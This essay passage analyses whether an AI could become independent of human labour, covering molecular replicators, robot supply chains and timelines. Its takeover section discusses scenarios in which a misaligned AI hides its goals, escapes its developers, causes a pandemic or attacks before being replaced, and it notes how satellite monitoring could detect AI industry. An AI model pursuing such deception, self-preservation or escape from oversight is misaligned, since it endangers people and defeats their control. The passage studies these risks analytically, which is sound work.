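At 5.5 tonnes of copper per megawatt, the paper's hundredfold expansion would need 20 billion tonnes, compared with 6.58 billion in known and estimated deposits. The deposit figure is too high because it counts reserves twice and includes copper already mined. Flanagan's data give 5 billion. The paper proposes using better technology to extract a small part of the vastly larger amount of copper in the Earth's crust, but most of that copper is in ordinary rock, where extraction would take enormous amounts of energy. Using less copper is a better solution. Binder's solar design needs under a tonne per megawatt because aluminium carries the power over long distances, so a hundredfold expansion would take about 1.6 billion tonnes.

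Nearly all the energy an industry uses eventually becomes heat. If nuclear plants supplied a hundred times today's energy use, they would add about 3.5 watts of heat per square metre of the Earth's surface, close to the warming effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. A thousandfold increase would add about 35 watts, enough to warm the planet by roughly 9°C before feedbacks such as melting ice. Solar power adds less heat, because the ground would have absorbed much of the same sunlight anyway, but dark panels absorb more than the pale desert sand they cover. At a growth rate of 0.59 a year, energy use would reach a hundred times today's level in about eight years and a thousand times in about twelve.

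## Biological and molecular replicators

Living things already copy themselves without mines, smelters or chip factories. A bacterium makes all its own parts, mainly from carbon, oxygen, hydrogen and nitrogen, which are abundant in air and water. In a conversation with Lee, Cotra said that AI might skip metal robots and become self-sufficient through a technology closer to biology. She imagined superintelligent systems in a data centre directing laboratory research by people and robots until it produced tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she suggests that AIs might eventually run inside such machines, which could replicate within hours.

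Biological and molecular replicators would avoid most of the bottlenecks in a robot industry, including gear reducers, rare earths and lithography machines. They could also start from an extremely small seed. A bacterium weighs about a trillionth of a gram, so growing from one cell to a tonne takes 60 doublings. At one doubling an hour, that takes two and a half days if nutrients don't run out.

### How fast living things double

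Small things can grow quickly partly because they have more surface area for their mass. An object scaled down to a tenth of its length has ten times as much surface per gram through which to absorb material. The table gives rough doubling times in good conditions.

| Organism | Doubling time | What it shows | What an AI industry would still lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bacteria | 20 minutes to several hours | A complete replicator can be microscopic | Large machines, and anything to run an AI on |
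| Duckweed | One to three days | Sunlight, air, water and dissolved minerals are enough | Electricity |
| Fruit flies | About a day at best | A fast replicator can have a brain, senses and limbs | Strength, and a way to give the flies instructions |
| Rats | About six weeks | A replicator can be strong enough to move and handle objects | Tools, factories and a supply of food |

Bacteria replicate fastest when their feedstock already contains many of the molecules they need. The gut bacterium *E. coli* doubles in about 20 minutes in a rich broth of such molecules, but takes about an hour if it has to make them from sugar and minerals.

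Duckweed, a tiny floating plant, is a better comparison for a power station that builds itself. It doubles several times faster than Binder's plastic solar film could, even in theory. But duckweed is over 90% water, and somebody would have to dry and burn the rest to generate electricity. If the plants stored 1–2% of an average 200 watts of sunlight per square metre, they would capture 2–4 watts, whereas Binder expects the film to produce 40 watts of electricity.

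Forethought calculated the figure for fruit flies. At 29°C, a fly takes seven days to develop from egg to adult, and a female can then lay up to 100 eggs a day. If every egg survived, a pair could become 202 adults in eight days. Forethought concludes that physical replicators with brains can double within days, but notes that nobody can program a fly the way they can program a computer. Flies and rats eat food made by other organisms, so neither species has closure on its own.

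Forethought bases its estimate that nanotechnology could double in days or weeks on these comparisons. The replicators would first multiply and then, by instinct or on instructions from an AI, start building more complicated machines. An embryo's cells similarly multiply and then form organs, but they build only another body. The time a rat takes to reproduce is therefore no evidence of how long a population of rat-like machines would need to build a chip factory.

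Forethought also extrapolates from learning curves. It estimates that 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth could power 100 trillion robots, about a billion times the number of humanoids companies had made by 2025. If robots became cheaper with each doubling, the doubling time could fall from a year to between a few days and less than a second before robots reached that limit. A doubling time of less than a second is implausible for physical machines, which suggests that the learning curves would stop holding long before then.

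### Machines that place atoms

Living things build with a limited range of materials. The engineer K. Eric Drexler has proposed machines that would combine the speed of living cells with the ability to make metals, semiconductors and diamond. The Foresight Institute's *Feasibility of Molecular Manufacturing* traces the idea to 1981, when he suggested positioning molecules exactly so that they would react only where the builder wanted. He named such devices "assemblers" in 1986 and published a detailed technical analysis, *Nanosystems*, in 1992. His later work favours desktop factories over free-roaming microscopic replicators, but these factories could still build more factories.

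The argument that molecular replicators would be fast is based on their size. An arm a millionth as long has a millionth as far to move, so it can repeat a movement a million times as often at the same speed. Freitas and Merkle apply this to an arm designed by Drexler, which has about 4 million atoms. If it placed a million atoms a second, the arm would take about 4 seconds to place as many atoms as it contains. Their chip-making machine takes about half a million times as long to produce its own mass.

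The four seconds cover only placing the atoms. A full replicator would also need machines to prepare the molecules, supply power and control the arm. The placement would have to be very accurate too. If one placement in a million went wrong, only about 2% of the arms would have no errors. To get 96% of them right, the error rate would have to be one in 100 million, unless the machine could correct mistakes or the design could tolerate them.

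Drexler's best-known critic was the chemist Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, hollow molecules of carbon. He argued that an assembler's "fingers" would be too fat to fit around all the atoms in a reaction and too sticky to let go of them. The two later debated this in letters published in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003).

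Drexler replied that his machines would position whole reactive molecules, whose atoms stay attached to their neighbours, so they would not need fingers for individual atoms. Enzymes, the proteins that speed up chemical reactions, and ribosomes, the cell structures that make proteins, do much the same. Smalley then asked how the machine would obtain its enzymes and replace damaged ones. He argued that enzymes work only in water, and that biology cannot make steel, copper or a silicon crystal. A machine that worked without water, he said, would need a kind of chemistry nobody knew.

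Drexler answered that his factories would use tiny conveyors and positioning devices, not enzymes, and would prevent unwanted reactions by keeping molecules apart until the right moment. Smalley agreed that pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, but expected it to be the wrong one most of the time. He thought very few reactions could work reliably this way.

Smalley's last objection seems to be his best, because Drexler could not point to a tested set of reactions large enough to build a factory. But the lack of demonstrations does not show that the machine is impossible. The dispute depends on how many useful reactions a positioning machine can perform reliably, and only experiments can settle that.

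The National Research Council published *A Matter of Size*, an assessment requested by the US Congress, in 2006. By then, researchers had used the tip of a scanning microscope to drive every step of a simple organic reaction, and others had placed single phosphorus atoms at chosen sites in a silicon crystal. These results count against the strongest version of Smalley's claim, though the work was slow and difficult.

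The Council concluded that molecules can assemble themselves into moderately complex materials and devices. But errors accumulate as the number of parts grows, and simple self-assembly cannot correct them. For more ambitious factories like Drexler's, the Council wrote that the attainable speed, error rate and efficiency "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". Researchers could model some of the necessary structures on a computer but lacked the tools to build them. The Council compared this work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on space rockets. Tsiolkovsky was right that rockets could reach space, but the first satellite was launched 54 years later.

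### Two replicators that start from finished parts

In *Modeling Kinematic Cellular Automata*, Toth-Fejel (2004) tried to show that a useful self-replicating machine need not be very complicated. His team at the defence company General Dynamics designed a machine for NASA's Institute for Advanced Concepts, which funded speculative ideas. The machine consists of small cubes that slide past one another and lock together. Groups of cubes carry parts, join them or control the rest of the machine.

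The design has 20 types of part, with a group of 98 cubes to join each type and another 300 cubes for control. That makes 2,260 cubes, rounded up to 2,300 in the study. At about 300 parts per cube, the machine has about 690,000 parts. Counting connections as well as parts, Toth-Fejel gives it a complexity score of at most 4.8 million, compared with about half a billion for a Pentium 4 computer chip.

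The score is a poor guide to how hard the machine would be to build. A chip factory prints millions of transistors at once, but this machine would have to pick up and join its parts one at a time. The project produced only designs and simulations, including an animation of the machine joining two parts. Building a single cube would take hundreds of similar steps.

Toth-Fejel found no major obstacles, but he assumed that finished parts would arrive in cartridges and that power would come from a wall socket. He also argued that the design would work whether Drexler or Smalley was right, since either man's preferred chemistry could supply the parts. That is true only because the design doesn't include making the parts, which is the hardest step.

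Clumps of living frog cells have gone further and produced copies of themselves. *Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms* (2021) describes clumps that move around a dish and press loose cells together. Over several days, the loose cells form new clumps that can do the same. This ability soon fades, so the researchers used AI to look for a starting shape that would make it last longer. According to the University of Vermont, the search ran for months on a supercomputer and produced several odd shapes, including one like Pac-Man. Clumps with this shape produced four generations of descendants.

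The loose cells play the same role as the ready-made cubes in the Cornell experiment. Each cell already has its own metabolism and genes, so the parent clump only has to gather the cells. The redesign also delayed the loss of replication but did not prevent it. Still, the experiment is a small example of AI improving a physical replicator in a way that one of the researchers said a human engineer would not have thought of.

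### What faster thinking could and could not speed up

Cotra finds it hard to give a very low probability to superintelligent AI inventing self-replicating nanomachines. She and Lee disagree about how quickly an AI far more intelligent than people could discover radically new technology. Lee accepts that enough intelligent AI would probably find a way to build such machines, but thinks it might need a new approach that takes decades to develop. Forethought's position is between theirs. It thinks AI might develop advanced nanotechnology before industry has grown much, but expects some research to have to wait for physical equipment for experiments.

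Suppose that developing a molecular replicator takes 200 month-long rounds of experiments, each depending on the results of the one before. The work would take almost 17 years even if the AI needed no time to think, and running more laboratories at once would not help much. But if the AI could predict results well enough to skip nine rounds in ten, it would finish in 20 months. The disagreement therefore depends largely on how many experiments good predictions could replace.

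Protein science offers some support for Cotra. Working out the shape of one protein used to take months or years of laboratory work, and AI can now often predict it in minutes. Researchers also use AI to design new proteins. David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for protein design, and in 2025 his laboratory reported enzymes designed from scratch that carry out multi-step reactions. This is progress on the first stage of the route Drexler described to Smalley, which starts with molecular machines that work in liquid and uses them to build more precise ones.

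But the AI that predicts protein shapes learned from well over 100,000 structures that people had measured over about five decades. No comparable collection exists for machines that place atoms, and an AI would have to create one through experiments or accurate simulations. Designing one enzyme is also much easier than designing a whole replicator. Toth-Fejel cites research estimating that one of the simplest known bacteria needs 265 to 350 genes to live in a laboratory. The functions of about 100 of those genes were unknown.

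Instruments could cause further delays, because in Drexler's plan each generation of machines helps to build the next, and an AI could not start on the last generation until the earlier ones worked. Experiments on bacteria are quicker, often giving results within days, while a wafer takes months. An AI might therefore learn by trial and error to improve living replicators faster than it could learn to make chips.

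On this evidence, Lee's estimate of decades is reasonable if research continues at about its present pace. The estimate is less convincing if an AI can replace most experiments with predictions, but nobody has shown whether that is possible for a complete replicator. Cotra's reluctance to rule out this route is also reasonable, but it is not evidence that the route would be quick.

Even a successful biological replicator might not make an AI independent. Organisms that grew fuel, plastics and building materials could supply most of an industry's materials by mass while the AI still ran on chips from ordinary factories. To end that dependence, the new technology would also have to do the AI's computing. The human brain shows that living tissue can support intelligence on about 20 watts, but nobody knows how to transfer an existing AI to living cells.

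## What different takeover scenarios require

An AI system could escape human control long before it could operate without people. Cotra treats these as separate milestones. An AI would have to be self-sufficient before it killed everyone, but it could plausibly take over the world and stay in control while people still did essential physical work. Published takeover scenarios differ in how much physical autonomy the AI has when people lose control and how much it gains later.

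### Extinction as self-destruction

Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that losing a conflict with a powerful AI looks at least as deadly as everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second. AI Impacts replies that if this happened in a society like today's, the AI would probably doom itself too, because power stations would stop, nobody would make spare parts, and the AI's chips would eventually fail.

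This argument assumes that the AI has long-term goals and must survive to pursue them. AI Impacts accepts that an AI without such goals might not mind destroying itself, but points out that it would also have less reason to seek power or kill anyone. It might still have some reason, and AI Impacts concedes that some humans commit murder-suicide. The argument also assumes that the AI understands how much it depends on people. An AI that underestimated how much maintenance a power grid needs could kill the people it relies on to keep the grid running.

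The self-destruction argument also assumes that the AI can wait without greatly reducing its chance of success. Suppose it has a 20% chance of surviving if it kills everyone now, and a 50% chance of getting what it wants if it waits until robots can run its industry. In that case it should wait. But if its developers are about to replace it with a model that has different goals, its chance of success if it waits might fall to 5%, and attacking now would be the better choice. The argument is therefore weakest for an AI that expects people to shut it down soon.

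In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, RAND scientist Michael Vermeer describes his team's study of whether an AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, disease or climate change. They found that it would be very hard but not impossible. The AI would need to have extinction as a goal, control the physical systems involved, persuade people to help while hiding its actions, and keep operating without human support. Society would collapse well before the last people died, so the AI would have to kill the survivors without anyone maintaining it.

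Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* answers that an AI already in control would be in no hurry, since it would have billions of years to carry out its plans. That is a good reply if the AI's control is secure. But an AI that still relied on human technicians couldn't take its time until it could replace them, and it would have to keep them alive and working until then.

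The self-destruction argument also applies to disasters far short of extinction. If half of all people died at random, nearly every power station, port and chip factory would lose about half its staff, including some people whose knowledge nobody else had. An AI that depended on those places would have good reason to avoid causing such a disaster.

### Living on salvage

The main reply to the self-destruction argument is that an AI would not need working industry on the day people died. In one version, an AI as capable as John von Neumann runs on one chip, with a solar panel and two robots it controls remotely. The robots collect more chips and panels from empty buildings, and each set runs another copy of the AI. The robots also build more robots from scavenged parts and repair one another. The AIs could then take as long as they needed to rebuild everything else.

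In the terms used earlier, these robots are a seed and the abandoned cities are their feedstock. Like the Cornell cubes, the robots could multiply without making any difficult parts, because people would already have made them. An AI that could do this would arguably count as self-sufficient by Cotra's definition even before it owned a factory. The dispute is therefore about how small the seed could be and how long the feedstock would last.

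| Supply | Rough lifetime without people | What could replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Grid electricity | Days to weeks | Solar panels and batteries that robots had rewired |
| Dexterous robot hands | One to two months of steady work | Simple grippers, or new hands from a machine shop |
| Robot bodies | About three years | Parts from other robots, then new factories |
| Batteries | 10–15 years | Batteries from cars, then new factories |
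| AI chips | Five to seven years, or longer if run gently | Stored chips, then a chip factory |
| Solar panels | 25–30 years | Panels from other sites, then new factories |

Electricity would run out first, and critics of the salvage reply sometimes rest their case on this. Most AI runs in data centres that need the grid, and backup generators usually hold only a day or two of fuel. Solar panels need no fuel, but most rooftop systems switch off when the grid fails. A robot would have to rewire them first, and robots today are worst at this kind of awkward, unfamiliar work.

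With enough solar panels, the AI could make its chips last for decades by running only some of them at a time. By Binder's figures, one AI chip with its share of a server uses about 1.5 kilowatts, roughly the average output of a large solar roof on a house. It can do the thinking of 16 workers, although that number is very uncertain. Suppose the AI gathers 100,000 chips that each last for six years of use. If it runs 10,000 at a time and stores the rest, the supply could last up to 60 years, as long as the stored chips don't deteriorate. The 10,000 running chips could do the thinking of about 160,000 workers and would need only about 0.4 square kilometres of solar panels.

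Rationing chips would therefore give the AI more than the roughly six years it would have to restart chip production if it kept them all running. Robot hands would run out sooner. If the world has 100,000 humanoids, a rough guess for late 2026, and each pair of hands lasts two months, they could do about 17,000 robot-years of work. That is about five months' work for the 40,000 builders that Denain and Rivière think it would take to put up factories for 10 million humanoids a year. Within months, the AI would have to make new hands or learn to manage with simple grippers. Hands are much easier to make than chips, and the machine shops would still be standing, but robots can't yet run a machine shop by themselves.

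Defenders of the salvage reply also argue that the AI could use a much simpler chip industry than ours. Electron-beam machines can draw finer patterns than EUV machines and are far easier to build. They are too slow for companies that must sell chips at a profit, but an AI with no competitors could fill warehouses with them. The AI would then not need EUV machines, which are the hardest machines in the supply chain to build, but it would still need most of the rest of the chain and its unwritten knowledge.

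Killing everyone would not always be suicide for an AI, because salvage could sometimes sustain it. An AI with a few thousand reliable, dexterous robots and the skill to repair them might well survive. With today's robots, killing everyone would be reckless, because the robots would probably wear out before they could build their own replacements.

### Keeping people at work

An AI that needs people can try to make them work for it. Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* describes AIs that are no more intelligent than humans and have no bodies, but can do anything a person can do remotely from a computer. Running such an AI costs far less than training it, so there could soon be very many copies. The essay argues that they could come to outnumber people and control more resources. These AIs would start at the lowest level of physical autonomy.

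Some workers might know they worked for an AI and be content with the pay, while others might not know or might be too frightened to refuse. In Cotra and Lee's example of workers who take instructions through earpieces, the AI would need willing or obedient manual workers but little human expertise. Lee thinks such a society would be possible at least a decade before robots could do everything people do at a reasonable cost. If so, an AI could for a long period run an economy but not survive without its human workers.

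AI Impacts doubts that an AI could persuade or enslave everyone it needed. Those people live all over the world and have different beliefs, so they would be much harder to win over than a small, hand-picked group. That is a fair objection to a plan that needs everyone's agreement. But dependence on workers gives them power only if enough of them can act together. Dictators have ruled countries whose people could have brought them down by refusing to work, because anyone who refused alone could expect punishment.

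The effect of a strike also depends on which workers refuse. A strike by a few thousand engineers who maintain lithography machines might harm an AI more than a strike by a million drivers, because the AI could replace the drivers more easily. A small fraction of the people who sustain an AI may therefore be able to stop it.

### How many people an AI needs

Nobody has counted the people who sustain today's AI. Cotra guesses tens of millions, and she and Lee disagree about how far that number could fall. Cotra imagines millions of robots doing most of the physical work, with only thousands of people filling the gaps. An AI that needed tens of millions of people would require the support of something like a country, but one that needed a few thousand could rely on something more like a company or a cult.

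Lee expects the number to stay far higher, at millions or perhaps hundreds of millions, because the remaining jobs are so scattered. He also argues that if an AI needed only a thousand bodies, it would not need people, because it could use humanoids that broke down every week and keep repairing or replacing them.

Much of this disagreement comes from how broadly the industry is defined. Globaia's map of the AI supply chain has 109 stages. If each stage had ten sites and each site needed ten people to cover every shift, the total would be 10,900 people, close to Cotra's figure of thousands. But the map leaves out most of the firms that supply valves, bearings, lubricants and food. If every site relied on a hundred additional sites with the same number of staff, the total would rise to about 1.1 million. Automation can reduce the number of people at each site, but reducing the number of sites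 takes a different kind of progress.

An AI could reduce the number of sites by accepting worse products, such as older chips and simpler motors, or by stockpiling things that few factories make. Either would bring the number closer to Cotra's but slow growth. I would be surprised if the number fell to thousands while the AI still used anything like today's supply chain, but the estimate is too rough to rule it out.

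### A robot economy that people build themselves

In AI 2027, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2025, the AI gets human workers without coercing them. An AI company's model, Agent-5, secretly has its own goals, but its advice is excellent and politicians come to trust it. In 2028, the United States and China each set up special economic zones to speed up military production. Investors put in trillions of dollars, and people who have lost their jobs to AI move there for high salaries. The AI directs them through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses as they build factories. Most of the new capacity is used to build more capacity.

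In the scenario, the zones make a million robots a month by the end of 2028. Their economy is estimated to double in about a year if fully autonomous, and faster while it can trade with the human economy. The American and Chinese AIs then agree on a joint successor, presented as a peace deal. The successor kills almost everyone in mid-2030, after the robots have filled the zones and much of the ocean. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a blog post by one of the scenario's co-authors, explains that the AI waits to act until it has automated enough of the economy to survive without people. The scenario's timetable is therefore based on the self-destruction argument.

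That timetable is faster than the evidence on robots suggests. If the million robots a month were all humanoids, they would need 72 million planetary reducers a year, 24 times current output. Denain and Rivière think a surge in demand could raise output that much by 2030, two years after the scenario's 2028 date. Humanoid production would also have to double about every four months from early 2026, whereas it has recently doubled every six months. In the scenario's defence, its robots are of many kinds, some of which would need fewer precise parts, and a superintelligent AI designs them.

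The scenario's growth rate gives a plausible number of robots by 2030. If production starts at a million a month and doubles every year, the zones would make about 32 million more robots by mid-2030, not counting breakdowns. This is similar to the number of people Cotra thinks sustain today's AI. That many robots would be enough only if each could replace a skilled worker and the zones could make their own advanced chips, which the scenario does not work out in detail.

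A delay of several years in building the robots would not by itself give people back control, because they lose it much earlier. In the scenario, December 2027 is probably the last month in which they have any plausible chance of keeping it, a year before the zones reach a million robots a month. At that point Agent-5 runs on ordinary data centres and people could probably still switch it off, so it avoids an open coup and gains influence through advice and lobbying. If robots took until 2040, the AI would have to keep people's trust for another decade, which would give people more chances to discover its goals.

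### Scenarios that end in nanotechnology

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, includes a story that also avoids the self-destruction argument. According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, an AI called Sable escapes from the company that trained it and acquires money, computers and human helpers. It treats rival AIs as its main threat. To weaken human control without losing the infrastructure it needs, it causes a pandemic that only its own medical advice can treat. People respond by devoting every available AI chip to running Sable.

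A tenth of the population dies within six months, and the shortage of workers ends resistance to automation. Factories later start making androids to replace the dead. About three years after its escape, Sable works out how to make itself far more intelligent. In about a week of experiments, it develops molecular machines that can build almost anything and can double in number as often as once an hour. Sable then no longer needs people, androids or ordinary power stations.

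To keep the whole economy going, the androids would have to replace about 350 million people, a tenth of the world's workers. Replacing them one for one would take 35 years at 10 million humanoids a year, the top of Denain and Rivière's plausible range. But Sable only needs to keep its own supply chain going. If 30 million people sustain that chain and a tenth of them die, Sable needs 3 million robots, less than four months' production at the same rate. That rate would be hard to reach during a pandemic, when the suppliers of reducers and motors have also lost staff.

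The week of experiments is much harder to defend, because Sable would have to build its instruments and learn from each round before planning the next. Yudkowsky and Soares describe the story's details as illustrations and predict only that people would lose to a superintelligence. That is reasonable for a story about an opponent whose moves nobody can foresee, but it makes the story no evidence of how quickly such machines could exist. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* notes that almost nobody has tried to estimate how long AI workers of a given ability would need to develop particular technologies.

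In an earlier, shorter version by Yudkowsky, which *Contra EY* quotes, an AI designs proteins, orders them from a laboratory, and persuades an unsuspecting person to carry out the first physical step. The result is a tiny factory that builds self-replicating machines. This AI needs only one helper and no robots, but its design has to work almost at the first attempt. Yudkowsky remarks that critics used to doubt whether even a superintelligence could predict how proteins fold, an objection he hears less often since the AI system AlphaFold 2 did so. The AI in his story would still have to design the rest of the replicator.

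Turchin's *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* explains why extinction stories so often rely on nanotechnology. Nanotechnology could be small enough to escape notice, quick to build, and independent of people and the power grid, and it might give the AI better computers than its rivals have. People would notice an ordinary robot industry, however, and attack it before it was finished. Many readers think nanotechnology and superintelligence are each unlikely, and the two together even less likely, so Turchin also describes a scenario without either. In that scenario, an AI gains power in one country by ruling through human politicians, builds a robot industry there, and then attacks the rest of the world.

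Turchin estimates that building this industry might take about a year, with chip factories as the main difficulty, and says it would have to grow to roughly the size of the world economy. At Binder's growth rate of 0.59 a year, a country with a fifth of the world's industry would need 2.7 years to reach that size, and one with a fiftieth would need 6.6. Both figures assume the country's industry is already automated and organised for growth. No single country makes all the equipment for advanced chips, so the AI would have to keep trading with the countries it planned to attack.

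### Growth that everyone can see

Every route to full independence except nanotechnology requires mines, chip factories and power stations, which are large and take years to build. People outside these projects would have plenty of time to notice them.

Outsiders already watch such projects closely. Epoch AI estimates the power, computing capacity and cost of the largest AI data centres from satellite images and permits. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* argues that such images could help verify future agreements on AI, because permits and company statements are not reliable enough on their own. According to Defense One (2021), analysts used software to count vehicles in 84 satellite images of a sensitive Iranian site. They dated the start of construction to within about two weeks and found that the number of vehicles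 rose ninefold over the next three months.

404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports that Epoch's estimates of cooling capacity can be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, and that Epoch may miss smaller data centres. A self-replicating industry would be much easier to detect than a small data centre because it would also need mines, refineries and transport. An AI would therefore have a better chance of growing with people's permission than in secret.

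But a satellite image of a robot factory doesn't show whether the AI running it is obedient or misaligned like Agent-5, and no single factory marks the point at which people should stop building more. In AI 2027, everybody can see the robots, and many people want more of them because the zones produce weapons, medicines and large profits.

Shutting down the robots also becomes more harmful as a country comes to depend on them. While robots make up 1% of industry, a government could shut them down with little disruption. Once they produce most of the country's food, electricity and medicine, shutting them down could kill many people, even if the AI still needed human technicians. People could therefore lose the practical ability to withhold supplies from the AI while it still needed those supplies.

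Rivalry between countries makes it harder to stop early, because a country that closed its robot factories alone would fall behind the others. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which is a recommended plan rather than a forecast, therefore has the United States and China slow down together. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the two countries would send auditors to each other's data centres and confine AI-driven industry to zones that everyone could monitor. The plan estimates that they could locate 98.5% of existing AI chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need over a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The AI Futures Project puts the chance that such a project would stay hidden and progress fast enough at under 10%.

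Those estimates depend on governments reaching an agreement and keeping it. Astral Codex Ten points out that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years and that the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons expired in 2026. With monitoring, each country would know when the other had broken the agreement, but both would still have to be willing to respond.

A reader of Understanding AI, Lee's newsletter, suggested a simpler safeguard: ban robots that can do the physical jobs only people can do now, such as repairing power lines and replacing servers. Computers would then still need people, which would deliberately preserve a vitamin part. Inspectors could check compliance with the ban more easily than they could check an AI's goals. But countries would have to give up very profitable machines, so the ban faces the same rivalry between them. It would also do little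 against an AI that could persuade or pay people to do those jobs.

The table compares the autonomy each scenario needs for people to lose control with what it needs for the AI to survive without them.

| Scenario | When people lose control | To survive without people | Weakest assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden extinction with today's industry | No physical autonomy | Full autonomy, which the AI lacks | The AI does not need to last, or misjudges its dependence |
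| Survival on salvage | A small group of skilled robots | The same robots, with scavenged chips and panels | Robots can replace their own hands and parts before they wear out |
| AI directing millions of workers | People do the physical work | The AI keeps people alive | Workers around the world go on cooperating |
| AI relying on a few thousand workers | Nearly complete automation | The AI keeps a few people alive | Only a few sites still need people |
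| AI 2027 | People do the physical work | A complete robot economy | People keep trusting the AI while it builds one |
| Yudkowsky and Soares's Sable | Human helpers and existing industry | Androids, then molecular machines | A week of experiments is enough to invent the machines |
| Yudkowsky's earlier story | One unsuspecting helper | Molecular machines | The design works with almost no experiments |
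| Turchin's single country | Human politicians as a front | A complete robot economy, including chips | The industry grows large enough before other countries attack it |

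## When physical independence could arrive

In most of these scenarios, the AI needs robots before it can do without people, so the danger depends partly on how long it must wait for them. Forecasts of self-sufficient AI range from a few years to never. Forecasters disagree more about when robots could do all the physical work without people than about when AI will be clever enough to run an industry.

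### Cotra's and Lee's dates

In January 2026, Cotra wrote that "there might be a self-sufficient AI population within five years" and that it was "more likely than not within ten". Her ten-year forecast meant that if a plague killed everyone in early 2036, the AIs could probably keep operating and growing for centuries. An AI that could run on salvage for a decade before failing would not count as self-sufficient.

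Her forecast assumes that physical and intellectual work are automated in parallel and that AI becomes much more intelligent overall. She also doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once AI is capable enough. She calls this an open research problem, so her estimate is a guess.

In Cotra and Lee's conversation, Lee put the chance of physical independence within 20 years at under 10%. His median was 50 years, and he gave a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens. He bases this mainly on his experience reporting on robots. About six years earlier, he had visited Starship, whose small wheeled robots delivered lunches on a university campus, and written that they seemed about to spread everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still not everywhere, even though they needed no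 major breakthrough. Waymo's self-driving software handled 99% of cases ten years ago, but most taxis still have drivers.

Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype of a humanlike robot to 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable ones. His overall median estimate is 50 years, so most of that time, 30 to 40 years, would go to developing the prototype and removing the last human tasks.

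Starship is a good reason to be wary of prototypes, but Lee himself says that its margins were thin. A robot that could do most manual work would be far more profitable, and an AI that had already taken control would not need profits or permits. His examples therefore apply better to an economy run by people than to one run by an AI.

### Which stages can overlap

Four things must happen before AI could be physically independent of humans. AI must become able to do the thinking, robots must become able to do the physical work, somebody must build enough robots and factories, and robots must take over the last tasks that humans still do.

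Much of this can happen at the same time. Companies can build robots before AI can control them well, then improve them later with new software. Suppliers can expand their reducer plants while engineers are still working on robot hands. AI can learn from chip workers while they are still doing their jobs, which is when learning from them is easiest.

If today's robot bodies are not durable enough, better ones must be designed before they can be mass-produced, and building the factories would then take months more. The last human tasks are likely to include dealing with rare faults, which nobody can practise on until they happen. If a fault occurs once in ten years at each plant, an AI monitoring 100 plants would see about ten cases a year, while an AI at one plant might wait a decade for its first.

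### AI that can do the thinking

The newest forecasts for this stage give the earliest dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, unless developers choose to slow down substantially. At that point, an AI company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The forecasters also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

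Lifland and colleagues' main evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress at about twice its historical rate. They calculate that AI's own contribution has multiplied the pace by 1.7. Even in their most aggressive forecast from less than three months earlier, the chance of such a large speed-up by November was under 4%. In their simpler extrapolations, the superhuman researcher arrives between July 2027 and mid-2028.

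These forecasts have changed quickly and could change again, in either direction. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo had just moved his median for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. But an error of a few years would matter less than it seems, because an AI could reach all of these milestones without controlling any robots. Even Lee would not be surprised if AI had the necessary mental abilities by about 2036, but he doubts that it would have enough robot bodies.

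### Robots that can do the work

The forecasting site Metaculus pools people's predictions, including some about when robots will be able to do certain tasks alone. For *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer*, the collective estimate of 19 forecasters is August 2030. Another question, by exmateriae, is about when general-purpose robots will be able to build a small house, and 16 forecasters estimate August 2032. For a reliable household robot, 53 forecasters on Metaculus (2024) also estimated August 2032, with a range from April 2029 to June 2038, though this forecast last appeared in an October 2025 copy of the page.

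Few people answered these questions, and the tasks are easier than running an industry. Like the Cornell cubes, a robot that assembles a computer from finished parts relies on others to make the difficult components. Still, building a house would require a lot of work in awkward and changing places, which robots are bad at now.

Many roboticists are more doubtful. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that today's best robots are very likely to fail at anything outside their training data. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, said in January that no company building humanoids knew how to make them smart enough to be useful. Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics said the idea that more training data will solve the problem is fundamentally flawed. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, claimed in January that humanoids would match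 human ability within the year, but with under a month of 2026 left, they are not close.

### Building enough of them

Production forecasts differ widely, mostly because they assume different managers and different demand. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) forecasts that companies will ship over 510,000 humanoids a year by 2030. Omdia, another research firm, thinks shipments of advanced robots could pass a million a year by the early 2030s, according to Fortune (2026). Morgan Stanley projects nearly a billion humanoids in total by 2050. *Robot Humanoid Diprediksi Lampaui Jumlah Manusia pada 2083* (Ginanjar, 2026) reports on an American and European study that projects humanoids will pass 10 billion and outnumber people by 2083.

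These forecasts seem to assume an ordinary market. Denain and Rivière also assume no help from superintelligent AI, but they add a surge in demand and consider 5 to 10 million humanoids a year plausible by the end of 2030, ten to twenty times IDC's figure.

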